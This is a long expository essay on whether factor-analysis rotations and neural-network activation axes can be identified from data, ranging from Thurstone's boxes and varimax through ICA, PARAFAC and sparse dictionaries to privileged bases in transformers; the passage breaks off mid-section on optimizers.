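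Raymond Cattell and his colleagues later ran similar studies with balls and with cups of coffee. *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices* describes each of these studies as a single demonstration, but one with an advantage over ordinary research because the true solution was known. Robert Sokal applied one of Thurstone's computational methods to four datasets and also found the true structure in the cases where he knew it.

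Varimax fails on Thurstone's second box problem, which has 26 variables. Only three of them depend on a single dimension. The others include products such as length times width and ratios such as length over height, as listed in R Documentation's *ThurstoneBox26*. The sources disagree on whether these boxes existed. Browne calls them hypothetical, while R Documentation says that Thurstone made up the first set and collected the second.

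Browne ran several rotation methods on these data, each from 100 random starting positions. Multiple starts are necessary because some criteria have more than one local optimum, a position that no small turn of the axes can improve.

| Method | Optima found | Starts that reached the right solution | Was the best-scoring optimum right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax, varimax | 1 each | 0% | no |
| Direct quartimin (oblique) | 1 | 0% | no |
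| Infomax, orthogonal | 3 | 15% | no |
| Geomin, orthogonal | 4 | 27% | no |
| Minimum entropy, orthogonal | 2 | 56% | no |
| Infomax, oblique | 6 | 12% | no |
| Geomin, oblique | 4 | 16% | yes |

The popular methods gave the same wrong answer every time, so a researcher who took this consistency as a sign of truth would have been misled. The less popular methods did find height, length and width, but usually at an optimum that scored worse than another. Browne concludes that nobody could have identified the right solution without knowing how Thurstone had made the data.

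Edward Cureton and Stanley Mulaik devised a partial remedy, a weighting that reduces the influence of variables that seem to depend on several factors. With this weighting, every method that Browne tried solved the box problem, and for a while he thought the rotation problem was solved. But he then constructed a counterexample with twelve variables. Ten of them depend strongly on exactly one factor each, and the other two depend weakly on two factors. Ordinary varimax recovers this structure almost perfectly. The weighting gives the ten clear variables a weight of zero, so the two weak ones alone determine the rotation, and a variable with true loadings of 0.9, 0 and 0 ends up with 0.52 on all three factors.

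So simple structure can find real causes, as it did with the boxes. But the right method depends on whether most variables have one cause or several, and for mental tests that is part of what psychologists want to find out.

### Naming noise

J. Scott Armstrong and Peer Soelberg tested whether being easy to name is a sign that a factor is real. Their 1968 paper, *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, presents what looks like a study of 50 employees who rated their supervisors on 20 traits. A standard analysis produced nine factors that accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. They named one factor "social leadership" because it had high positive loadings for warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious, and another "fascism" because it had negative loadings for sensitive and democratic. They found it easy to name all nine factors and to recall earlier research that supported them.

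The ratings were random numbers from a published table, and the two researchers had attached the trait names before the analysis. They ran it only once, so they didn't pick the most plausible of many results. Nine of twenty unrelated variables would already account for 45 per cent, so the 71 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The figure is higher than 45 because the analysis finds the directions in which chance correlations are largest, and these correlations are quite large in a sample of only 50.

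Armstrong and Soelberg then surveyed 46 factor-analytic papers from six journals. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, and 21 reported neither reliability nor validity. Armstrong and Soelberg suggested analysing each half of the sample separately, writing down the expected factors in advance, or running the same analysis on random data for comparison. Any of these checks would probably have shown that the nine factors were spurious. But none of them would have helped with the problem of rotation. If the correlations are real, both halves of the sample will show the same clusters, and varimax will rotate the axes to roughly the same positions in each half. The factors will therefore replicate, but factors from a different rotation would replicate too.

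Writing down the expected factors in advance is useful only if the method could fail to find them. In a Procrustes rotation, the researcher specifies a target table of loadings B and looks for the transformation T that brings the actual loadings Λ as close to B as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of squared differences between ΛT and B. The method is named after the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed. In 1967, John Horn used random data to show that such a rotation can appear to support arbitrary hypotheses.

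A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the loadings of p tests on m factors are pure noise, and we may use any oblique rotation. Each column of the target is a point in p dimensions, and we can match it with any point in the m-dimensional subspace that the loadings span. On average, a random subspace captures a share m/p of the column's squared length. The typical cosine between the column and our best match is therefore about √(m/p), and any target would fit perfectly if there were as many factors as tests. With Armstrong and Soelberg's 20 traits and nine factors, the typical cosine is about √0.45 = 0.67, so noise alone would produce what looks like decent support for the theory.

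Target rotation also has honest uses. Browne recommends specifying only the loadings that should be zero, then checking which of them are not near zero after rotation. He points out that a researcher who keeps changing the target in response to the results is exploring the data rather than testing a theory.

Some researchers think outside knowledge should guide the rotation from the start. Brown and Robyn (2004), in *Reserving a Key Place for Reality*, defend this approach with a study of how French people see their national identity. The study correlated people instead of tests, so each arrow stood for a participant. Because the researchers were interested in nationalism, they turned an axis by hand until two French administrators at the European Union's headquarters lay near one end and an official of the National Front near the other. The axis can't be evidence that French opinion runs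 from nationalism to supranationalism, because the researchers put it there. But it was a real finding that these participants were nearly opposite each other, because the researchers hadn't known this in advance and turning the axis couldn't have produced it. Varimax gave much the same overall solution.

### Is simple structure the wrong goal?

Ertel's objection is more radical. He thinks rotation to simple structure does harm even when it works as intended, because most things in nature have several causes. We see thousands of colours with three kinds of cone cell, so a method designed to match each colour to its own receptor would misrepresent how colour vision works.

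One of Ertel's examples is a German textbook's analysis of blood pressure data from 90 men. Their systolic pressure (during a heartbeat) and diastolic pressure (between beats) had been measured six times within half an hour. Before rotation, the first factor was overall blood pressure and the second was the difference between the systolic and diastolic readings. Varimax replaced them with a systolic factor and a diastolic factor, which the textbook called the only sensible solution. Ertel argues that this solution makes no physiological sense, because there is one pressure, which varies over the heartbeat, and drugs for high blood pressure aim to improve it as a whole. In his view, the difference factor is needed because systolic pressure reacts somewhat more strongly to outside influences.

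This is a good argument against the claim that simple structure is always best, because Ertel relies on physiology rather than the loadings. It is a weaker argument for his own alternative, a rotation called Varimin, which looks for complex loadings where varimax looks for simple ones. Varimin would presumably do badly on variables that each have one cause. Even for blood pressure, doctors find both descriptions useful. They record systolic and diastolic pressure and also calculate the mean pressure and the difference between the two.

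Ertel's other example is an early drug experiment. Hamilton analysed an anxiety questionnaire and found two unrotated factors, general anxiety and a contrast between mental and bodily symptoms. When patients took benactyzine, their scores changed on the general factor but not on the contrast. Hamilton argued that rotating to simple structure would have hidden this.

The "mental anxiety" and "bodily anxiety" axes are at 45 degrees to the general anxiety and contrast axes, so a drug that moves people by one unit along general anxiety, and not at all along the contrast, moves them by 0.71 units on each of the other two. Both descriptions are correct, but we would expect equal effects if general anxiety is real, whereas someone who believes in two separate kinds of anxiety has to explain them. The experiment is therefore some evidence for the general factor, though another drug might relieve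 only the bodily symptoms and support the other pair of axes.

### Two disputes over 45 degrees

Psychologists have had two long arguments almost entirely about the angle of the axes. In both, the two sides largely agreed on the plane and looked for evidence outside the correlations.

Hans Eysenck described personality using the factors extraversion and neuroticism. He linked extraversion to the brain's level of arousal, which he thought was higher in introverts, and neuroticism to how strongly a person's emotional system reacts. Ertel quotes him as writing in 1981 that no "statistical magic key (not even simple structure)" could rule out other rotations, so Eysenck knew that he needed biological evidence to choose among them.

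In 1970, Eysenck's former student Jeffrey Gray used biology to argue for turning the axes by 45 degrees. One new axis, anxiety, runs from stable extraverts to neurotic introverts and reflects sensitivity to signs of punishment. The other, impulsivity, runs from stable introverts to neurotic extraverts and reflects sensitivity to signs of reward. Much of the evidence came from sedatives and brain damage. In animals, drugs such as barbiturates weaken responses to signs of punishment more than responses to signs of reward. In people, damage to the frontal lobes seemed to reduce both neuroticism and introversion, which is two changes on Eysenck's axes but a single reduction in anxiety on Gray's.

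As with Hamilton's experiment, this favours the axis along which the intervention acts. But it didn't fix the angle very precisely, and Gray later placed anxiety at about 30 degrees from neuroticism instead of 45. Other drug studies gave more complicated results. In 1980, William Revelle and colleagues found that caffeine helped impulsive people on a test of verbal ability in the morning and hindered them in the evening. People low in impulsivity showed the reverse pattern. Sociability, the other main part of extraversion, didn't show the effect. These results were evidence against the idea that extraverts simply have a lower level of arousal, but they didn't show that Gray had the right axes either.

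Evidence that a trait is heritable helps even less, although Thurstone had placed his hopes on heredity. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for a substantial part of the variance in both extraversion and neuroticism. Suppose they account for 50 per cent in extraversion and 40 per cent in neuroticism, and the genetic influences on the two traits are uncorrelated. For an axis at an angle θ from extraversion, the share is 0.5 cos²θ + 0.4 sin²θ. Anxiety and impulsivity both lie at 45 degrees, so the share is 45 per cent for each. All four traits would be heritable, so finding that a trait is heritable doesn't show that its axis is the right one. To learn more, we would need to know which traits particular genes affect. For example, if many genes affected anxiety but not impulsivity, that would support Gray.

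The other dispute is about mood. In 1980, James Russell arranged words for feelings in a circle around two axes: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from sleepy to alert. (Researchers have since looked for these two axes in language models.) Five years later, David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes at 45 degrees to Russell's, which they called positive affect and negative affect. Idealized coordinates show how the two systems are related:

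| | valence | arousal | positive affect | negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Distressed | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Sad | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Happy and sad are exact opposites in both systems, but the names caused a good deal of confusion, because calling positive and negative affect independent makes it sound as though people can easily be happy and sad at the same time. In 1993, Donald Green and colleagues showed that errors in how people fill in questionnaires can make happiness and sadness look much less opposed than they are. This was an important correction to the measurements, but it didn't favor either set of axes, since both predict that happiness and sadness are opposites.

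Watson and his colleagues also presented evidence from outside the questionnaires. Positive affect rises and falls over the day, while negative affect shows little daily rhythm. Positive affect also correlates with extraversion, and negative affect with neuroticism. They suggested that one brain system makes people approach rewards and another makes them withdraw from threats. The daily rhythm is the best of this evidence, because it resembles an intervention that moves people along one axis and leaves the other alone. On Russell's axes, valence and arousal would have to rise together in the morning and fall together at night. That explanation is more complicated but not absurd, since sleepy people may also enjoy themselves less. The links to personality are weaker evidence. If Gray is right to rotate extraversion and neuroticism, then a match between moods and Eysenck's traits is no reason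 to keep the mood axes where Watson put them.

By the end of the 1990s, the two sides had moved closer together. In 1999, Michelle Yik, Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett showed that the rival systems fit into a single plane, where the position of one set of axes can be calculated from the other. Their result didn't establish whether the brain has separate mechanisms for valence and arousal, for positive and negative affect, or for neither pair.

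## When can data fix the axes after all?

Eysenck and Gray turned to evidence from drugs and brain damage because correlations couldn't determine the angle of their axes. But two clouds of data points can have the same correlations and quite different shapes, and some shapes make a particular set of axes stand out. The axes can be rotated freely only if the method uses nothing but correlations or the data come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, where the correlations already determine the shape.

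### A square and a round cloud

Suppose two unobserved variables, or sources, are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. A plot of their values fills a square if each is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and forms a round cloud if both follow the same Gaussian distribution. In both cases, the two coordinates are uncorrelated however we rotate the axes. Correlations therefore can't reveal the square's orientation, even though it is visible in the plot.

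Turning the square changes the distribution of points along each axis. Excess kurtosis is one measure of that distribution's shape. To calculate it, we standardize a variable, average its fourth power and subtract 3, which makes the result zero for a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is −1.2 for a uniform (evenly spread) variable and 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails.

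Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, derives how kurtosis depends on direction. If two independent sources have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, then along an axis at an angle θ from the first source it is

κ(θ) = κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ

At 45 degrees, cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ are both 1/4, so the square's excess kurtosis is −1.2 × (1/4 + 1/4) = −0.6.

| Angle from the first source | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
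|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 0 | 3 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 45° | −0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the uniform and Laplace sources, we can find the true axes by rotating the axes until the kurtosis is furthest from zero. For Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is the same at every angle.

Turning the square also makes its coordinates dependent. On the true axes, a point whose first coordinate is 1 can have any second coordinate between −1 and 1. On axes at 45 degrees, the corners of the square lie on the axes, 1.41 from the centre, so a point whose first coordinate is close to 1.41 must have a second coordinate close to zero.

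### What independence determines

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method based on this observation. It assumes the data are x = Az, where z is a list of independent sources and A is a table of numbers called the mixing matrix. Each column of A is the direction in which one source moves the data. If the data are activations, we hope each column is the direction of a concept.

Pierre Comon proved the central theorem in 1994. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states that when there are as many sources as measured variables, the sources are identifiable if and only if at most one of them is Gaussian. They are identifiable only up to order, sign and scale, because we can always list the sources in a different order, or double a source and halve its column in the mixing matrix.

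Correlations only partly determine A. With two sources of variance 1, A has four entries, but the variances and covariance of the two measured variables give only three equations, leaving an angle unknown. We can find the angle by requiring the recovered sources to be independent. This works because of a theorem by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then any variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. So if the sources are non-Gaussian, choosing the wrong angle mixes them, and the results are always dependent. The angle can still be found if one source is Gaussian, because a rotation that mixes it with a non-Gaussian source also makes the results dependent.

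Kurtosis is a convenient way to find the angle, but the theorem doesn't require it. Forré gives the example of a variable that is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a or −a. Its excess kurtosis is zero, though it is not Gaussian. Sources like this are identifiable, but we would need a different statistic to find them.

The theorem also extends to cases with more sources than dimensions, which matters because a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. If no source is Gaussian, the directions are identifiable as long as no two of them lie along the same line. But knowing the directions isn't enough to recover the values of the sources. With three sources in a plane, for example, each point gives two equations for three unknowns, which is the same problem as with factor scores.

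Non-Gaussianity is easy to measure in a network's activations, but it is also easy to miss when the measured direction mixes many sources. Suppose 100 independent sources each have an excess kurtosis of 7. A direction that mixes them equally gives each a weight of 0.1, so its excess kurtosis is only 100 × 0.1⁴ × 7 = 0.07. Activations can therefore look Gaussian along nearly every axis we try and still have identifiable sources.

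The independence assumption is more of a problem. We can test whether the components that ICA finds are independent, and if they clearly aren't, the assumption is wrong. It is probably wrong for most concepts. For example, a text about Paris is more likely than others to contain French words. Even if the components pass the test, their independence may come from the texts rather than the model. In the earlier example with two sentences, suppose that "deference" and "formal rather than polite" vary independently across a collection of texts, while formality and politeness don't. ICA would return the first pair even if the model's later layers used formality and politeness.

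### Varimax as statistical inference

In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) use the same mathematics to defend varimax, the most popular rotation in psychology. They apply it to principal components rescaled to equal variance. The part of the varimax formula that involves squares is then the same for every rotation, so only the fourth powers matter, and varimax finds the axes with the highest total kurtosis.

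Given enough data, varimax provably recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if they are independent and each has positive excess kurtosis. For example, two Laplace factors have a total excess kurtosis of 6 along the true axes but only 3 after a 45-degree rotation.

The kurtosis has to be positive, though. For the square, the total kurtosis is −2.4 along the true axes and −1.2 at 45 degrees. Varimax would therefore return the diagonals, which are as far from the true axes as possible.

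Rohe and Zeng show that sparse factors meet this condition. Any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis. If a factor is zero in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, its excess kurtosis is 7. On this view, Thurstone's search for zeros was also a check that the data weren't Gaussian. He told researchers to plot each pair of factors and look for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the origin. He wrote that a figure with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

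Rohe and Zeng looked for such streaks in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, using a table that recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each article. They kept eight principal components. Plots of these components showed clear streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

This is a good answer to the claim that rotation is always a matter of taste, but it helps psychologists less than it may seem, because they usually apply varimax to the loadings instead of the scores. The theorem covers this case only if the loadings behave like independent random draws from heavy-tailed distributions. With four tests, there are only four draws per factor, and a researcher picked the tests. The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, whereas most psychologists think mental abilities are correlated.

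We can collect as many activations as we like and plot them to look for streaks. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines how the number we need depends on the number of factors and how heavy their tails are. But more data won't make dependent concepts independent.

### Factors that change strength separately

In 1944, Raymond Cattell proposed fixing the axes by studying two groups or situations in which the same factors operate with different strengths. This works even if the data are Gaussian. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure*, quotes Cattell's reasoning that a real factor should keep its pattern of loadings while all of them rise or fall together, and that "a mere mathematical abstraction" would not behave this way.

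Take the four tests from before, with uncorrelated verbal and spatial factors of variance 1. Now suppose that a second group differs only in that verbal ability has a variance of 2. The verbal and spatial factors are still uncorrelated, but the general factor and the contrast now each have a variance of 1.5 and correlate at 0.33. If we require uncorrelated factors in both groups, we must use the verbal and spatial axes. If the variance of general ability had doubled instead, we would have had to use the general factor and the contrast. Unlike varimax, Cattell's rule is not biased toward either theory.

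Cattell's method worked poorly at first. He could apply it only to uncorrelated factors, and a study of hunger and thirst in two populations of rats gave discouraging results. The study should have been an ideal test, because food deprivation varied more in one population and water deprivation varied more in the other. But Cattell doubted that his method had given a meaningful solution, whereas simple structure produced recognizable drives.

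Harshman removed the restriction by building the idea into the factor model itself. His model, PARAFAC, describes the score of person j on test i on occasion k as

xᵢⱼₖ = aᵢ₁bⱼ₁cₖ₁ + aᵢ₂bⱼ₂cₖ₂ + … + eᵢⱼₖ

Here a is a loading, b is a person's score on the factor, and c is the factor's strength on that occasion. Suppose we replace two factors with mixtures of them. If one factor doubles in strength between two occasions and the other stays the same, the make-up of each mixture changes, and no fixed set of loadings can describe it. The wrong axes therefore fit the data worse, so we don't need a separate rule to choose the rotation.

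Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, summarize when data can fix the axes. Any two factors must change in strength by different percentages between some two occasions. Their loadings must also differ by different percentages between some two tests, and their scores between some two people. Joseph Kruskal supplied the most general proof. In an early application, Harshman analysed four frequencies in the speech of 11 people saying eight vowels, and found three factors that agreed with existing theories of vowel quality.

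Harshman and Lundy point out that uniqueness means little by itself, since principal components are unique too. They recommend running PARAFAC on two halves of the data and comparing the axes. This check is more informative for PARAFAC than for varimax, because if the factors hadn't changed strength separately, the axes in each half would depend on noise and probably not match.

The main weakness is that a factor must rise or fall by the same proportion for everyone. If a course improves verbal ability only in people who did the homework, the model doesn't apply.

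Language models suit this method well in one respect, because a researcher can run the same sentences under many instructions and record every activation, then check the fit and compare halves of the data. But an instruction to be polite might add a fixed amount of politeness to every sentence instead of multiplying what is already there, so the proportionality assumption needs testing too.

### When the mixing is not linear

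So far, each source has moved the data along a straight line. If the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, the sources' independence no longer determines the axes. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed this for ICA in 1999.

We can see why by drawing a circle inside the square and stirring the points within it. Each point turns around the circle's centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and shrinks to zero at the circle's edge. Stirring doesn't bunch the points together, so they still fill the square evenly, and the two coordinates are still independent. But for most points inside the circle, each new coordinate depends on both old ones. An unknown nonlinear function could include this stirring or its reverse, so the data can't show which coordinates are the original ones.

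Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any independent sources with a probability density, infinitely many reversible functions mix every source with every other almost everywhere without changing the sources' distribution. Non-Gaussian sources let the data fix the axes in the linear case, but not when the mixing can be nonlinear.

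They also tested whether methods for separating such factors work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random seeds. The settings and the seed seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but there was no apparent way to identify them without the true labels.

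Extra information can also solve this problem. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, pair each data point with an extra observed variable, such as the time of measurement. They then train a classifier to distinguish these pairs from ones in which the extra variable is randomized. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extend the approach to noisy data and to fewer sources than measured variables. If the sources are independent given the extra variable, and their distributions change with it in a sufficiently rich way, we can often recover them up to order and a separate transformation of each. For example, we might get the cube of politeness instead of politeness. But if, roughly speaking, only the averages of the sources change, we can recover them only up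 to an unknown linear mixture.

This resembles Cattell's idea, with the extra variable corresponding to his different situations. For a language model, the extra variable could be the topic or language of a text, both easy to observe. We can check whether the recovered sources are independent within each topic, but the activations alone aren't enough to determine whether the true sources satisfy the assumptions, because a different kind of process could have produced the same data.

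### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can fix directions without requiring them to be statistically independent. Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of at most s directions from a large dictionary, which may have many more directions than the space has dimensions.

The first condition is that in any set of 2s directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, two different combinations of s directions could add up to the same activation. The condition involves 2s directions because subtracting one such combination from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that equals zero. When the condition holds and we know the dictionary, each activation has only one sparse description.

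For the dictionary itself to be unique, the data must also be varied enough. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that s + 1 activations for every combination of s directions are enough to make the dictionary unique up to order, sign and scale, as long as the weights aren't specially arranged. With 1,000 directions and three active at a time, there are about 166 million combinations, so meeting this condition takes about 665 million activations.

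That many examples aren't always necessary, but they do need to vary in which concepts occur together. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", we can replace the direction for "dog" with one for "dog plus animal". The new dictionary fits equally well and uses one active direction for a dog instead of two, so a method that favors sparsity would select it.

We can partly check the first condition using cosines. If no two directions have a cosine above μ in absolute value, then any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent. For μ = 0.1, this covers sets of up to ten directions, which guarantees the condition for up to five active at once. For μ = 0.5, it covers sets of at most two, so the guarantee holds for only one active direction. The bound is conservative, and real dictionaries may exceed it.

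But these cosines come from a learned dictionary, and the theorem is about the dictionary that generated the data. The theorem also assumes that the sparse description is exact. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations only approximately, and the remaining error could contain many weak directions. Even if a unique dictionary exists, training may not find it.

### Testing for preferred directions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, developed a test of whether a network's activations have any preferred directions at all. CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, so that matching pairs end up close together. The test has three steps:

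1. Find the principal components of the embeddings, rescale them to equal variance and drop the first, which mostly reflects the average.
2. Calculate two statistics: the average size of the components' excess kurtosis, and the highest varimax score that any rotation achieves.
3. Turn each image's vector by its own random rotation, recalculate the statistics, and repeat this many times to see what values to expect if no direction is special.

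Comparing the data with randomly rotated copies is more careful than checking whether the kurtosis is zero. If some images have longer vectors than others, the data can have heavy tails in every direction, even if no direction is special. The rotated copies keep the same lengths, so the comparison accounts for this effect.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 images of random noise. The p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax, so there was no sign of preferred directions. Random vectors that hadn't passed through CLIP had p-values of 0.55 and 0.60, respectively. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, both statistics were far outside the range of values for the rotated copies, and a plot showed radial streaks like Thurstone's.

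So rotating the axes of these embeddings changes something we can measure, but the test can't show that varimax finds the right axes. One of the paper's examples of rotation-sensitive data is a pair of Gaussian clouds with different centres, which needn't involve several independent concepts. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that structured noise could affect the result.

They then used varimax to divide CLIP's embeddings into 50 concepts. On a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, they removed the concepts that seemed to represent backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. When the task was to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities and the misleading cue was eyeglasses, it rose only from 74.2 to 75.1 per cent. They compared these results with those from the original embeddings and from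 a reconstruction using all 50 concepts, but they didn't test removing background concepts found along other axes. The bird result is therefore good evidence that the removed directions carried information about backgrounds, but it doesn't show that varimax was needed to find them.

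## Do neural networks have axes of their own?

The embeddings that Zhao and colleagues tested had preferred directions, but their test couldn't show where these directions came from. They might reflect the data, the network's architecture or the way it was trained. We can analyse the architecture mathematically. If we can change the axes of a network's activations and adjust its weights so that every output stays the same, then the function the network computes doesn't single out the original axes.

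### Which changes a transformer allows

The matrices that read from the residual stream or write to it can absorb a change of axes. Let h be the stream for one token, W a matrix that reads from it and V a matrix that writes to it. To rotate the stream by R, we replace every V with RV and every W with WR', where R' is the reverse rotation. The stream becomes Rh, and a layer that computed Wh now computes WR'Rh, which equals Wh. We treat the token embedding matrix as a V and the unembedding matrix as a W. All layers have to use the same R because each layer adds its output to what is already in the stream.

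The argument so far works for any invertible linear map R, with its inverse in place of R'. But layers normalize the stream before they read it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain.

Take the earlier point (3, 1), with gains of 2 and 1 and a layer with weights 1 and 2. The root mean square is √((9 + 1)/2) = 2.24, so the normalized point is (1.34, 0.45). The gains turn it into (2.68, 0.45), and the layer outputs 2.68 + 2 × 0.45 = 3.58. Unequal gains don't single out the coordinates, because we can fold them into the weights, which then become 2 and 2. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the point becomes (2.83, 1.41), its root mean square is still 2.24, and the weights become 2.83 and 0. The layer outputs 2.83 × 2.83/2.24 = 3.58, as before.

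Stretching one axis no longer preserves the layer's output. If we double the first coordinate and halve its weight, the root mean square rises to 4.30 and the layer computes (1 × 6 + 2 × 1)/4.30 = 1.86. Normalization therefore allows only rotations and stretching all axes equally. The final activations still allow any invertible map, because nothing normalizes them again before the unembedding matrix is applied. Rotations alone leave plenty of freedom, since a rotation in 1,280 dimensions has 818,560 free angles.

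An older kind of normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which deletes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). It would turn (3, 1) into (1, −1), so a two-dimensional model with LayerNorm would lose the "deference" axis. In 1,280 dimensions, the stream loses only one direction, and we can still rotate the rest freely. If we subtract the mean from everything the layers write, LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm, and even this exception disappears.

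Inside a layer, we have a different freedom to change basis. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K x for each token x. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix A and all keys by the inverse of its transpose, every dot product stays the same. We can also apply any invertible map to the values, the vectors a head copies from one token to another, if we adjust the matrix that writes them to the stream to undo it.

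Position encoding restricts how the axes of the queries and keys can be changed. Many models use rotary encoding, which groups the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A change of axes is still allowed only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Such a change can only rotate each pair by some angle and scale it by some factor. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 128² = 16,384 to 64 × 2 = 128.

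The other main part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes a list of hidden numbers, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned 45 degrees clockwise, the same point is (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes. To keep the computation the same, we can only reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, multiply one by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

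| Activations | Changes that leave the outputs intact |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation, the same at every layer |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Any such rotation that keeps the all-ones direction in place |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible linear map, chosen separately for each head |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | One turn and one stretch per pair of coordinates |
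| Values | Any invertible linear map, chosen separately for each head |
| Hidden neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and rescaling by positive numbers |
| Hidden neurons with most other nonlinearities | Reordering |

The architecture thus gives hidden neurons a privileged basis but makes the coordinates of the residual stream arbitrary.

Engineers now use this freedom to compress models. Quantization saves memory by rounding each number to one of a few levels, just 16 with 4 bits. If one coordinate is 100 and the others are around 1, levels that reach 100 are so far apart that everything else rounds to zero. A random rotation in 1,280 dimensions spreads the 100 over all coordinates, at about 100/√1280 = 2.8 each. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated language models this way, and the rotation removed the extreme values without changing the output. Its 4-bit version of Llama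 2 with 70 billion parameters kept 99 per cent of the original's performance on tasks given without examples. SliceGPT, a related method from the same year, rotates the stream to its principal components and deletes those with the least variance. It uses a different rotation in each layer, so it needs extra matrices to convert between them.

### Coordinates that stand out anyway

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. If the coordinates are arbitrary, none of them should look special. Elhage and colleagues asked why large values would line up with coordinates, since a feature in a random direction would spread over all of them.

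In one model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A value counted as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6.

They also calculated the kurtosis of each token's 1,280 coordinates and averaged the result over many tokens, whereas the kurtosis described earlier was for one axis across many data points. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian distribution. If every feature has a random direction, their sum should look Gaussian too, so the excess kurtosis should be about zero. A single large coordinate can raise it a lot. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one is 20, the excess kurtosis is about 71.

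The model's activations were far from Gaussian. After a random rotation, the same activations had an excess kurtosis of almost exactly zero, so the heavy tails belonged to the coordinates and not to the cloud of points as a whole. (A value of zero wouldn't have proved that the coordinates were ordinary, because features might happen to have Gaussian strengths.)

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. LayerNorm was an obvious candidate because it treats coordinates separately, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

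Another possible cause was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the trained model, its loss hardly changed. The differences were much smaller than those between models trained from different random seeds.

They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, all layers shared a rotation, while in the other, every read and write had its own. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the stream's excess kurtosis was almost exactly zero in both. In the rotated coordinates that the layers worked in, however, the heavy tails reappeared with the shared rotation and nearly vanished with independent rotations. It seems that a single layer can produce only a small effect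 and that large outliers need many layers working in the same coordinates.

This left the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Nearly all language models at the time used Adam, which handles each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but said they had not conclusively shown it.

### How an optimizer can prefer an axis

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move.

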